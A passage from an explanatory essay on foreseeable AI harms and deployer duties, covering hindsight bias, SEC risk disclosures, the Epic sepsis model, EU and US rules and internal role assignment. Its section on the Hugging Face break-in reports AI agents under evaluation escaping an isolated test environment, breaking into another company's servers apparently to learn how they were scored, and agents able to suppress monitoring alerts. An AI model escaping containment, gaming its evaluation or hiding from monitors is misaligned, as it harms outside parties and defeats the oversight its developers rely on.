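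Harms can also look obvious only because they happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. In one of his experiments, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told some readers nothing about how the war ended and told the others that one of the outcomes had occurred. Readers who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21 per cent among readers told no outcome and 38 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

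Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants considered, as if at a planning hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Another group saw parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged a property, and considered whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had instructions to treat the precaution as necessary if the chance of a flood was greater than 10 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the planning group thought the city should take the precaution, but 57 per cent of the trial group thought the city was negligent not to have taken it. A third group received a warning about hindsight, and 56 per cent of them still found negligence.

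The flood experiment shows that the same decision can look prudent beforehand and careless afterwards, even to people who know about hindsight bias. An organisation that says "nobody could have known" and a claimant who says "it was obvious" may therefore both be sincere. The experiment doesn't show that the planners were right, and they may have underrated the danger.

### Records with dates on them

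The best protection against hindsight is a record made before the harm. If the agency notes in March that 12 of 500 sampled refusals were wrong, later events don't change that figure. The record can help the organisation as well as its critics. If the agency found a low error rate and decided against the outside check, the note is evidence that the decision was reasonable at the time.

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) note that laws and policies often refer to "reasonably foreseeable" harms without setting a standard. They propose that officials judge a team by its documented process. The team should plan who takes part, look for possible harms, act on what it finds, and evaluate how well it did. If it skipped a step or did one badly and harm followed, officials should hold it liable for failing to address a foreseeable harm. Katzman and colleagues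 concede that no standards yet exist for these judgments, and that some companies will follow the steps only for show. Even then, they argue, investigators could use the paperwork to test later claims about what was foreseeable.

A process test is also fairer than judging forecasts by results, because when a team foresees a harm and prevents it, its prediction turns out false. The Knight Institute's essay gives the example of discrimination by machine-learning systems, which has so far done less damage than the research literature might have led people to fear. The essay credits researchers who demonstrated the bias early and argued against careless use. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much harm there would have been without them.

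The essay responds to Collingridge's dilemma in a similar way. It proposes looking for specific features of plausible near-term systems that make harm more likely in today's institutions, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. Deployers have an even easier task, because they usually know which system they are buying and whom it will affect. They can also start in one office and check the results while it is still easy to withdraw.

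Negligence depends on what a reasonable person *should* have known. Organisations may be tempted to avoid keeping dated records, but a lack of records is a weak defence when the danger was common knowledge in the trade.

### What companies said before 1,901 incidents

Companies listed in the United States already produce dated records of this kind, because they must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used those filings in *Whose Risks Count?* to see which AI harms companies had mentioned before they happened. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

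In 45 per cent of those incidents, at least one company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. In half, no company disclosed it either before the incident or in its next filing. In most of the rest, companies disclosed it only afterwards. Companies disclosed risks of technical failure much more often than risks of harm to society at large. They disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, in 67 per cent of cases where a system failed, erred or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of cases that involved disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem or concentration of power.

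Deployers were less likely than providers to have disclosed the type of risk before an incident. It was already in a filing for 58 per cent of incidents where the company had provided the system, 38 per cent where it had both provided and deployed it, and 24 per cent where it had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI.

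A company can know about a harm and leave it out of its filings because the harm will never cost investors anything, so it does not follow that half of AI harms are unforeseeable. Allmendinger and colleagues observed only the filings, not what companies knew or what the harms cost. They think the missing harms are mostly those for which nobody can make the company pay.

The filings are more informative when they do mention a risk. A company that has warned investors about accidents with its driver-assistance features, as Tesla had before 93 per cent of its incidents in the study, can hardly claim later that it did not foresee them. But many of the warnings are boilerplate. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a sentence like "our AI may produce errors" is too vague to show which precaution to take. The sample is also skewed,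 because five large companies account for 76 per cent of the incidents and databases built from press reports omit incidents the press did not cover.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, which makes it harder for a large company to claim that a common type of AI failure was a surprise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

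In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August report that hundreds of agents had taken part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, because it had built the agents and was using them in its own research.

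On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

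If only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, California's claim is plausible even without the disputed facts. Engineers isolate a test environment because they think whatever is inside might do damage outside. OpenAI need not have foreseen which company the agents would attack, or the previously unknown software flaw they used, any more than the Post Office in Edinburgh had to foresee an explosion. It seems fair to use the isolation as evidence against OpenAI, because it shows only that the company anticipated the danger, and a company that had tested such agents without isolation would be in a much worse position.

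Whether OpenAI took enough care is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on dates. If its June logs record agents outside the test environment, the burden of stopping the evaluation would probably have been small compared with the danger. If most of the 80 losses of control came after July, they are weak evidence of what the company should have known before then. The same caution applies to another part of the complaint. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said it had discovered that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That is worrying, but the October announcement is not evidence of what the company knew in July.

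OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* weakens this as a defence of OpenAI's precautions, because the case recognised that a whole industry may be taking too little care. The reply also comes close to conceding foreseeability, since a lab can anticipate a problem that every major lab has identified.

The court may never decide whether OpenAI was negligent, because California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which deals with dangers to the community. The state is asking for an order changing the company's practices, the return of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

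### Where foreseeability matters less

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Under the Hand formula, a deployer that has taken every worthwhile precaution owes nothing for the harm that remains, so the victims bear the loss.

Strict product liability deals with part of this problem. The injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.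 English law is narrower. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that it imposes strict liability for AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. A patient harmed by defective stand-alone diagnostic software could therefore have a strict liability claim in Ireland but not in England.

Foreseeability still matters under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court deciding this must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence is hard to prove because it depends on what anyone could have known, rather than on what a reasonable company would have known.

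The directive also leaves out most of the harms discussed so far. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination by itself. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, and usually covers deployers only if they substantially modify the system. Neither a claimant who wrongly lost 1,500 dollars in benefits nor a family turned down for a flat could use it. Preventing harms like theirs still depends largely on what the deployer can foresee and what it does about it.

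## What a deployer must find out and do before switching a system on

An organisation can prevent only the harms that somebody in it knows about, so taking responsibility in advance has to include a duty to find out. Suppose a lorry driver's brakes fail on a hill, and he truthfully says he didn't know they were worn. His ignorance excuses him if a garage inspected the brakes last month and missed the fault, but not if nobody has looked at them in three years, because he could easily have known. If ignorance were always an excuse, a deployer could best protect itself from blame by learning as little as possible about its own system.

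The duty to investigate needs a limit, since a deployer could always run another test. The Hand formula suggests stopping when another test would cost more than the harm it could help to prevent. A test is also pointless if no result would change the decision. A firm that uses AI to tidy up meeting notes can stop after a quick trial. An agency whose software refuses people money has to do more, though it will still miss some things. No test before launch could find a fault that the provider introduces in an unannounced update a year later.

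### Preparing the benefits agency's launch

Suppose the benefits agency has signed its contract but has not yet let the software decide a claim. Its managers should start by writing down what the software is for. "Help with claims" is too vague to test, so they might write "Recommend approval or refusal of housing claims from tenants". A caseworker who reads this a year later will know that nobody has checked the software on homeowners.

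Next, the agency needs a list of the people the system could harm. Claimants whose money it wrongly withholds come first, but those it wrongly approves can also suffer if it later demands the money back. Caseworkers at the counter or a local advice charity probably know which claimants have confusing paperwork, such as those who have several employers or have recently changed their name.

The managers should then set a tolerance, the highest error rate at which they will launch, before they see any results. Someone who has just seen an error rate of 1.4 per cent may well decide that 1.5 was acceptable all along. A useful comparison is how often the caseworkers wrongly refuse claims today. If they get 3 per cent of claims wrong and the software gets 2 per cent wrong, switching it on would spare 400 people a year a wrongful refusal, so a long delay for further tests would also do harm. In this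 example, the caseworkers do better than that, and the managers settle on 1 per cent.

The agency can now run the software on last year's claims without the software's decisions reaching anybody. If the software refuses 400 of 2,000 old claims, an experienced caseworker has to read only those 400 files to count the wrongful refusals. At twenty minutes a file, this costs 6,000 dollars. She should not see what the agency decided last year, because those decisions contain mistakes, and software that repeats them would look more accurate than it is.

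A small test can be nearly worthless. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors at all in n claims is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the software's true error rate were 2 per cent, twice the tolerance, it would process 30 claims without an error 55 per cent of the time, but 300 claims without an error only 0.2 per cent of the time. However, a rule that allows no errors in 300 claims would also reject good software. Software with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the tolerance, would fail nearly four times in five. If the agency tests 2,000 claims, it can allow up to 12 errors. Software with a true error rate of 1 per cent would then pass about one time in 25, and software at 0.5 per cent would pass about four times in five.

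Software can have an acceptable overall error rate and still treat one group badly. Suppose it makes 12 errors, and so passes, but 8 of them fall on the 100 claimants with several employers. Its error rate is 0.6 per cent overall but 8 per cent for that group. Over a full year of 40,000 claims, about 160 people in the group would wrongly lose money. The agency could launch the software for everyone else and leave this group's claims to caseworkers, but only if it had put the group on its list.

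Whatever the managers decide, they should record the date, the software version, the tolerance, the results and the name of whoever approved the launch. The version matters because the provider may replace it within months. If the agency has kept its 2,000 test claims and the caseworker's verdicts, it can run the new version on them and read only the new refusals.

The agency also needs a way to decide claims without the software. If a caseworker takes twenty minutes per claim, 40,000 claims take about 13,300 hours, or roughly eight full-time jobs. An agency that abolishes all eight jobs on launch day cannot switch the software off, whatever problems it later finds. Keeping two of them, and deciding in advance that people facing eviction go first, would let it protect at least the most urgent cases while it hires.

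### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of why deployers should test a system on their own cases comes from American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

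In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of a vendor's sepsis model on 38,455 of its own hospital admissions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's results with the vendor's. In the team's test, the model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. About 2,500 patients in the sample had sepsis, so the model flagged roughly 7,000 people, was right about 840 of them and missed some 1,700 who had sepsis.

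Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model rescored every patient every fifteen minutes and could flag the same person repeatedly, so the number of alerts per case was much higher. The review *Transforming sepsis management* gives a figure of about 109 alerts for each true case.

Much of the difference from Epic's figures came from how the company defined sepsis. Epic had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model can do well on that measure by picking up signs that a doctor is already treating the patient, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A hospital that had only the vendor's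 range of 0.76 to 0.83 would have had no reason to suspect this.

A good result at another hospital would not have been enough to show that the model would work locally either. Patel and colleagues list results from nine hospitals in a later study, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A reliable warning would presumably be most useful at those hospitals.

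Some tools perform well when tested locally. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 across outside studies, close to the 0.80 the company reported. When Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's sepsis model on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments, it scored between 0.906 and 0.960. A hospital choosing among these tools could not have known which would perform well without testing them.

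### The second version

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

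The model still needed local adjustment. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next twelve hours. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform in a hospital that switches it on untuned. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

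They also tested the new version only after it was in use, because the four systems already relied on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off. They acknowledge that this could have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct.

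Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by testing the sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. The software scored patients every fifteen minutes during 198,494 visits in 2024 and stored the scores where they could not affect care (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. The model caught 82 per cent of cases at a balanced setting, on the definition used to train it, and clinicians would have had to assess about nine patients for each one who had sepsis. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could report the most favourable one.

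Many hospitals do not test in this way. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61 per cent had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias. Practice may have improved since, but Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

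### What EU law requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the general duties of organisations that deploy high-risk AI, the legal category for systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Before launch, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives about the system. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's database, and must not use it if it isn't.

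Other duties begin once the system is running. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A European version of the benefits agency would clearly have to do the assessment, but an ordinary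 letting agency probably would not unless its software counts as judging creditworthiness.

The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

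The deployer then sends the results to the national authority. The assessment covers much of what the benefits agency's managers would want documented, but it requires only descriptions. The agency does not have to test the software on its own benefit claims or set a limit on errors, so it could file a complete assessment without knowing how often the software is wrong.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more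 expensive.

If a system is in service before the new date, the Act will generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A public agency that launches its software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it must write an assessment, and a bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system might never have to write one. The regulation's preamble extends this treatment to later copies of the same model, so the bank might be able to buy the system in 2029 and still be exempt. This gives deployers and providers an undesirable incentive to launch early and change little.

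The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that legislators postponed them without fixing this. People who want stricter rules and people who want looser ones can agree with her that the delay alone does not settle what the rules should be.

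The amendment also made two smaller changes that affect preparation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though they are not obliged to.

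The postponement affects when a regulator can act under the AI Act. It does not make any harm less foreseeable, and the law of negligence, data protection and discrimination still applies.

### The American deadline of April 2026

The US government set an earlier deadline for its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave them a year to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for adverse effects, training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. This goes further than Article 27 because it requires agencies to test a system and to stop using it if they don't.

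Federal agencies' one-year deadline for managing AI risk fell on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

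NASA told the journalists that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updated inventories and did not answer. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph someone and check the face against a database.

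Some agencies removed the obligation by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with an AI records-management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom used to make decisions about people's rights. But the agency that has to do the work also decides whether the work is necessary. A reclassification would be easier to trust if the agency published its reasons and someone outside the project had approved it.

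### Banks and private companies

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced 2011 guidance for American banks on validating their models. Much of its advice would suit any deployer. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible and the bank goes ahead, it should explain the model's limitations to the people affected by that decision, restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

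But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank that scores loan applications with a conventional statistical model, but not one that gives the same applications to an AI agent. The regulators still expect banks to work out suitable controls for excluded systems from their own risk-management practices, which leaves each bank to improvise for the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Rapid change is a poor reason to exclude these systems from the general advice to validate first, though it is a good reason not to prescribe a particular statistical test.

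The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The duties of other private deployers in the United States depend on the state and the industry. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was to require impact assessments from companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and housing. The legislature postponed it in 2025, so a deployer there should work from the current statute rather than summaries of the original. In health care, a 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applied to hospitals and other recipients of federal money. It gave them until May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce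 the risk of discrimination. Because the rule dealt with discrimination, a tool that is equally bad for everyone, as a weak sepsis model might be, could satisfy it.

### When the assessment is only paperwork

Critics of these duties say that organisations will fill in the forms and carry on as before. NASA's inventory is some evidence for this, and so is Article 27, which requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify compliance. Mantelero (2024) had already worked on the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. A good template will save time and prompt people to consider groups they would have forgotten, but they can complete even an excellent one without looking at a single claim.

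The best remedy is for the paperwork to include the result of a test that the system could have failed. A deployer can write "We have considered the risk of wrongful refusals" whatever the error rate. If the paperwork records that the deployer allowed 12 errors in 2,000 claims and found 31, the system can't be launched unless a named manager overrules that result in writing.

Some evidence suggests that organisations change what they do when failing to meet a requirement has consequences. Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses around the deadline, although FedScoop does not report what was wrong with them. In its second sepsis model, Epic addressed several faults that outside testers had found in the first. Both cases show changed decisions, which are weaker evidence than a fall in the number of people harmed.

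### What the provider does not share

For many purposes, a deployer can assess a system even if the provider keeps its code and training data secret. The Michigan researchers compared scores with what happened to patients, and the benefits agency can compare refusals with claim files. The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the same approach to models that banks buy from vendors. A bank may not receive the code, data or method, but it can still check the outputs against real outcomes and keep checking.

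The deployer needs the provider to explain how it arrived at its accuracy figures. In 2018, the most useful questions to ask Epic would have been what it counted as sepsis, when it considered the sepsis to have started, and which hospitals the patients came from. A deployer has the most leverage before it signs, so it should put such questions in the tender and require notice of updates in the contract. A provider's refusal to answer is relevant to the decision to buy.

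European law helps only in part. Deployers can use the information that providers must supply with a high-risk system, and in similar cases they can rely on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out. Relying on the provider's assessment saves work, but it could repeat the problem with Epic, whose customers relied on the vendor's account of its own product. The 2026 amendment gives companies that legally take over the provider's role, for instance by substantially modifying a system, a right to be told about known limitations and failure modes and to have technical access for testing. Ordinary deployers do not get this right.

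Outside testing cannot detect harms that show up only in many firms' combined records, such as the possible discrimination in the letting agency's tenant scores. Firms would have to combine their records to find these harms, but the EU's new permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias bars other parties from accessing that data. Each firm could probably still send the provider anonymous totals, such as how many applicants from each group the software advised against.

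### What a small organisation can afford

Most organisations have nothing like Mass General Brigham's digital health department. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins, and those in larger health systems, were more likely to test models on their own patients. If testing before use is a duty, poorer hospitals will either neglect it or do without tools that might help their patients.

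The cheapest tests are often the most informative. Reading 400 refusals costs the benefits agency 6,000 dollars, mostly for an experienced person's time. A small hospital would find it harder to validate a sepsis model, because it might see only a few dozen cases a year. It could validate the model jointly with similar hospitals nearby, or ask the vendor for results from hospitals of its size and type and treat them as provisional. Because the first Epic model's performance varied so much between hospitals, those results would be less useful than the hospital's own, but more useful than the vendor's average.

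A small deployer can also limit what the system may do so that there is less to test. For example, a charity with three staff might run a hardship fund that receives more applications than they can read. It could let software approve the straightforward ones and pass all the others to a person. The software could then never wrongly refuse anyone, and the charity would need to check only for unjustified approvals and for delays to the applications passed to a person. If it has nobody to read those applications, it should not use the software to decide who gets help.

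## Who answers for what inside the organisation

Reading refused claims, testing updates and answering worried claimants all take working hours, and in a busy office such tasks easily end up belonging to nobody. Several people may watch for problems, but one named person should be responsible for each task. That person needs up-to-date records, enough time free from other duties, and the authority to have work paused when they find a problem. A deputy should take over when they are absent.

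An organisation has role clarity about an AI system when, for each foreseeable failure, one named person has the task of dealing with it and the information, time and authority to do so. Role clarity also requires that someone takes over when that person leaves or the system changes.

London Business School's *Who's in charge* similarly lists time, authority and understanding as what people need to stop an AI system. Murugan Anandarajan of Drexel University says that without clear authority, human oversight becomes informal and inconsistent, and people correct the system's decisions afterwards instead of supervising it.

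An organisation chart does not make clear who is responsible for what. It shows that the head of claims reports to the director, but not who reads the refusals when the head of claims is on holiday. Charts are also organised by department, and AI failures often do not clearly belong to one department. If an update makes the benefits software misread payslips, IT will have installed the update, claims will send out the resulting refusals, and procurement will hold the contract.

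A committee that only advises does not make anyone answerable for AI risk. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes what managers and lawyers tell its author when asked who is responsible for that risk. One frequent reply is "We have a committee." The members usually have other full-time jobs, meet now and then, and make recommendations that nobody in particular has to carry out. Another reply is "IT says it's fine", although IT staff typically check whether a tool is secure and compatible, not whether it refuses the right people. The column reports conversations, not a survey, so it does not show how common these replies are in general. A committee is still well placed to debate what error rate to tolerate, but it is poorly suited to handling a fault that needs an urgent response.

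### Matrices and lines of defence

The simplest tool for assigning roles is a responsibility matrix, often called RACI after its four roles. Each row is a task and each column is a person. The "responsible" person does the work, the "accountable" person answers for it, others are "consulted" beforehand, and the rest are "informed". By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person. For testing an update, the agency's systems analyst might be responsible, the systems manager accountable, the vendor consulted and the director informed.

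A matrix makes it easy to spot rows with no accountable person, or with two. But it has no column for time or authority, and it goes out of date. The consulting firm Deloitte notes that such matrices assume fixed authority, whereas work with AI also needs rules about who may override the system and where disputes go. Suppose the agency's matrix has a caseworker approving each refusal, and an update later lets the software send refusals directly. The matrix would still list the caseworker as accountable for an approval step that no longer exists.

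Banks and other large organisations often use "three lines of defence". The staff who run a business activity manage its risks, a separate risk or compliance team sets limits and checks their work, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. A mistake has to get past all three groups, but each may relax because the other two exist. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the banks' failures after the 2008 crisis, concluded in 2013 that the arrangement had created a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

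A letting agency with eight employees is too small to have three separate lines of defence, but it can still ask someone who did not choose the tenant-scoring software to reread a few of its rejections.

### The accountable executive

The same commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most British financial firms. A regulator must approve the people in a firm's most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Larger firms must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together and take reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information they need to take over.

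Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a senior manager if it shows all of the following:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The original legislation would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced that rule in 2016. A manager who took reasonable steps is not liable, even if the result was terrible.

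A case about ordinary software shows what reasonable steps can involve. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, run by another company in the same group, and many customers lost access to their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 under one of the regime's conduct rules, which also requires reasonable steps. It found he had not done enough to make sure the bank checked whether the supplier was ready. Any manager who buys an AI system is in much the same position, because they too have to examine the supplier's assurances.

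There is little evidence on whether the regime prevents harm. In the authority's 2020 evaluation, a large majority of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their regulator. Fines like the one at TSB are rare. Still, an organisation outside finance could easily copy the regime's written statements, and could write one for each of its managers in an afternoon.

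### What a board has to watch

In some places, company directors have a legal duty to make sure they hear about serious problems. The best-known example is in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In the *Caremark* case (1996), a Delaware court explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them on whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Carelessness is not enough to make them liable, and shareholders who bring these claims usually lose.

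Shareholders got further in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination that never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the company's business. In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Both cases settled before trial.

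By analogy, the directors of a driverless-taxi company should receive regular reports on how safely its cars drive. The argument is weaker for a supermarket that uses AI to sort job applications, because its business does not depend on hiring software. The duty also does little for victims, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

The content of the reports also matters. The World Economic Forum (2026) warns that boards expect AI agents to crash or invent things, but that the more serious failure is an agent that very competently pursues a badly chosen target. If the benefits agency's director received only figures for running time and money saved, software that refused valid claims would look excellent. One line with the number of wrongful refusals in last month's sample would be more useful to the director.

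### The benefits agency's list

The agency can set out its roles on one page by filling in the parts of the definition for each failure it can foresee. The table gives job titles, but the agency's own copy should name a person in each place.

| Foreseeable failure | Who deals with it | Information and time | Authority | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software refuses valid claims | Head of claims | Results from a caseworker who reads 100 refusals a month | Return any type of claim to caseworkers | Deputy head of claims |
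| An update changes the software's decisions | Systems manager | Ten days' notice, and staff time to rerun the 2,000 test claims | Delay the update | Systems analyst |
| A refused claimant faces eviction | Duty caseworker | The claim file and the software's reasons, with an hour free each day | Approve payment that day | Next caseworker on the rota |
| The agency has to manage without the software | Director | A weekly count of waiting claims | Hire temporary staff | Deputy director |
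| The same software fails at another agency | Vendor's product manager | Fault reports from every customer | Warn the agency within a day and disable the faulty feature | Vendor's second contact |

Filling in the table reveals problems that a list of names would not. Reading 100 refusals a month takes a caseworker about 33 hours, nearly a quarter of a full-time job. If she also keeps her whole caseload, she will probably skim the files or stop reading them, and the head of claims will have no results to act on.

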